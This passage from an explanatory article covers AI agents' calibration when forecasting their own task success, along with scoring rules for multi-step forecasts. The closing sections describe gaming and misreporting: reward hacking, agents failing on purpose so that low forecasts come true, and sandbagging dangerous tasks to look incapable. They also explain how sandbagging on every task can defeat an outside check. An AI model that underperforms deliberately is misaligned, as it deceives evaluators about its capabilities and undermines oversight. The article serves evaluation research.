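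Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues set two conditions for supporting the claim that agents cannot tell whether their work will hold up. The forecasts had to exceed the scores on hidden cases, and the models had to expect less than half of the drop in score from provided to hidden cases where that drop was largest. The first condition was met. The second was met for tasks whose hidden cases differ from the provided ones by design, where the models expected 27% of the drop. It was narrowly missed for tasks whose provided cases come with their answers, where they expected 55%. The results are therefore strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, but they meet only part of the criteria for the claim.

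It is less clear how far this overconfidence extends to ordinary engineering, because the benchmark excludes tasks on which a leading agent already did well. This selection lowers the actual scores, so it can make any forecaster who doesn't know about it look overconfident.

An attempt's score on the provided test cases gave a better forecast than the models' own reviews did. It was 18 points too high on average, while the models' forecasts were 21 points too high. When choosing the best of eight attempts, going by the test score captured 50% of the possible improvement over a random attempt, compared with 41% for the model's forecast. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since on some tasks the agent could not calculate this score itself.

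A stronger model may also be a better reviewer than the model that did the work. Suvarna and colleagues had models read the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each TBLite task and score each attempt from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-9B picked a passing attempt on 54% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 on 65%, while a random pick would pass 42% of the time and a perfect reviewer would find a passing attempt on 85% of the tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, but only one had passed.

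### Asking about effort instead

The word "confidence" may be part of the problem. *Beyond Confidence* had 12 models answer questions from 38 sources, ranging from chess problems to reading comprehension. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10, including how much effort it had spent and how able it was to solve the question. The researchers turned the ratings into estimates of success, reversing the scale for effort because more effort suggests a harder question. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

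| Rating | Calibration error, standard questions | Resolution, standard questions | Calibration error, hard questions | Resolution, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Forecasts beat a constant forecast equal to the pass rate only if their resolution is greater than their calibration error. On the hard questions, confidence did not meet this condition for any of the 12 models, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet came very close. Effort met it for seven of the 12, but its average advantage over the constant forecast was only about 0.004.

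Effort ratings have low calibration error partly by coincidence, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a probability of success. An evaluator with some past results could recalibrate any of these ratings, so resolution is the fairer way to compare them. On hard questions, effort ratings had more than twice the resolution of confidence ratings.

The researchers controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source, because a model's effort rating might only reflect how hard the question looks and so add nothing to a difficulty rating. Effort, ability and the other ratings of competence largely kept their predictive value. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model's self-assessment could improve a difficulty-based forecast. However, difficulties estimated from other models' results may predict success better than outside ratings do, in which case self-assessment would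 add less. Most of the questions are also far shorter than the work people give to agents.

In a further test on the hard questions, the researchers let the models decline to answer. Claude was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline after considering its confidence, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered, and when it considered effort instead, on 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved with any version of the prompt, going from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. Accuracy on answered questions is not a proper score, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest ones.

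### Forecasts revised during the run

In 89% of runs in Cole and colleagues' study, the agent logged an estimate of its result while it worked. These estimates were 25 points above the hidden score on average. In about half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its work would not generalise, but its forecasts in those runs were just as far off as in the others.

If an agent states a probability of success at every step, the evaluator has a whole list of forecasts for a single outcome. Raghu and colleagues score each forecast against the final result and add up the scores with fixed weights. With the Brier score, the penalty for a run of T steps is

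w₁(f₁ − y)² + w₂(f₂ − y)² + … + w_T(f_T − y)²

The correct forecast at each step is the probability that the agent will eventually pass, given everything that has happened so far, so it can go up or down. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 over three steps and then fails. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which emphasise early forecasts, the weighted squared-error penalty is 0.18 + 0.213 + 0.015 ≈ 0.41.

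Each term is strictly proper, so if the weights are positive and fixed in advance, the forecaster minimises the expected total by reporting its actual probability at every step, even though all the forecasts concern the same outcome.

Combining an agent's forecasts before scoring them can reward dishonesty. Suppose the success probability is 0.5 after the first step, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. Honest forecasts at the two steps average 0.6 or 0.4. If the evaluator scores this average, the agent can exaggerate its second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 to bring the average to the correct 0.7 or 0.3, which improves its expected Brier score by 0.01. If the evaluator scores the lowest forecast, the agent can gain by forecasting 1 at the first step. If the evaluator scores only the last forecast, the earlier ones don't affect the score, so the agent has no incentive to make them honest.

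The requirement of fixed weights is easy to break. Raghu and colleagues' proof assumes that all runs have the same length, but their default weights depend on the length. In a run of T steps, the first forecast gets a weight of 2/(T + 1). Suppose an agent passes half its runs, and that successful runs take three steps and failed runs take nine. The first forecast gets a weight of 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones. The agent therefore minimises its expected penalty by first forecasting a success probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71, although the true probability is 0.5. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the weights from the maximum number of steps allowed, so that each step's weight is known before the run starts.

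When a run stops early, the evaluator may never learn whether the agent would have passed. If she can restart the run many times from where it stopped, she can estimate the probability of success at that point and use that probability to weight the penalties for a pass and a fail. The scoring rule then remains proper for forecasts made before the stop if two conditions hold. Given the task, the time of the stop must not depend on when the outcome would have become clear. Given the history of the run, the stop must provide no further information about the outcome. A fixed step limit meets both conditions, but a monitor that halts runs because they seem likely to fail does not.

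Raghu and colleagues ran an agent 500 times on WebShop, an online shopping benchmark. They excluded 192 runs that ended because the agent produced unreadable output, since such errors are probably related to whether the agent would have succeeded. Of the other 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The runs that reached the limit were about three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups.

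The agent's recalibrated forecasts had an average log penalty of 0.816 on the finished runs alone. Counting the stopped runs as failures lowered the penalty to 0.657. This drop came from adding runs with assumed outcomes, not from better forecasts.

Many evaluators don't need this assumption because they define success as passing within the limit. They count a run that reaches the limit as a failure, so the rule rewards an honest forecast of passing in time, which is usually what a manager with a fixed budget wants to know.

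### When the forecaster controls the outcome

When the probability of success is fixed, a forecaster gets its best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the probability it believes. But an agent forecasting its own success may be able to change its chance of success. If it has a 0.7 chance of passing a task and forecasts 0.7, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it instead forecasts 0 and fails on purpose, the forecast is accurate and the penalty is 0. The log score has the same flaw.

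Raghu and colleagues rule this out by defining the success probability for an agent with a fixed way of acting. An agent that can abandon a run breaks this assumption. Halfway through, it could lower its forecast to 0, give up, and avoid any penalty on the remaining steps.

One remedy is to add a reward, R, for passing the task. Under the Brier score, an agent that tries, succeeds with probability p and forecasts honestly then expects R × p − p(1 − p), while one that deliberately fails and forecasts failure gets 0. Trying is better whenever R > 1 − p. With R = 1, the honest agent's expected total is p², which rises with p, so the agent does best by making success as likely as it can and forecasting honestly.

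No fixed reward works for every task under the log score. At p = 0.01, the expected log penalty for an honest forecast is 0.056, so the reward R must exceed 5.6, and this minimum grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is another reason to prefer the Brier score when a developer trains a model on its own forecasts.

An evaluator can also separate the forecast from the run. Cole and colleagues asked for forecasts after each run had ended, when the model could no longer change the result. Suvarna and colleagues asked beforehand but compared each forecast with many separate attempts. In both studies the forecasts were too high, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had forecast failure and then failed on purpose.

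Cole and colleagues found that agents tried to get a better task score without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). A model might instead fail tasks deliberately to look less capable, for example to avoid restrictions on its release. Suppose it could pass a dangerous task 90% of the time. An honest forecast of 0.9 would have an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If the model instead forecast 0.02 and deliberately failed 98% of its runs, it would look incapable of the task, and its expected Brier score would improve to about 0.02.

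Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a model tried its best. A difficulty-based forecast can be an outside check. If the model's results on other tasks imply a success probability of 0.8, but the model forecasts 0.02 and fails, the evaluator has a reason to investigate. The check doesn't work if the model has also been failing the other tasks on purpose.
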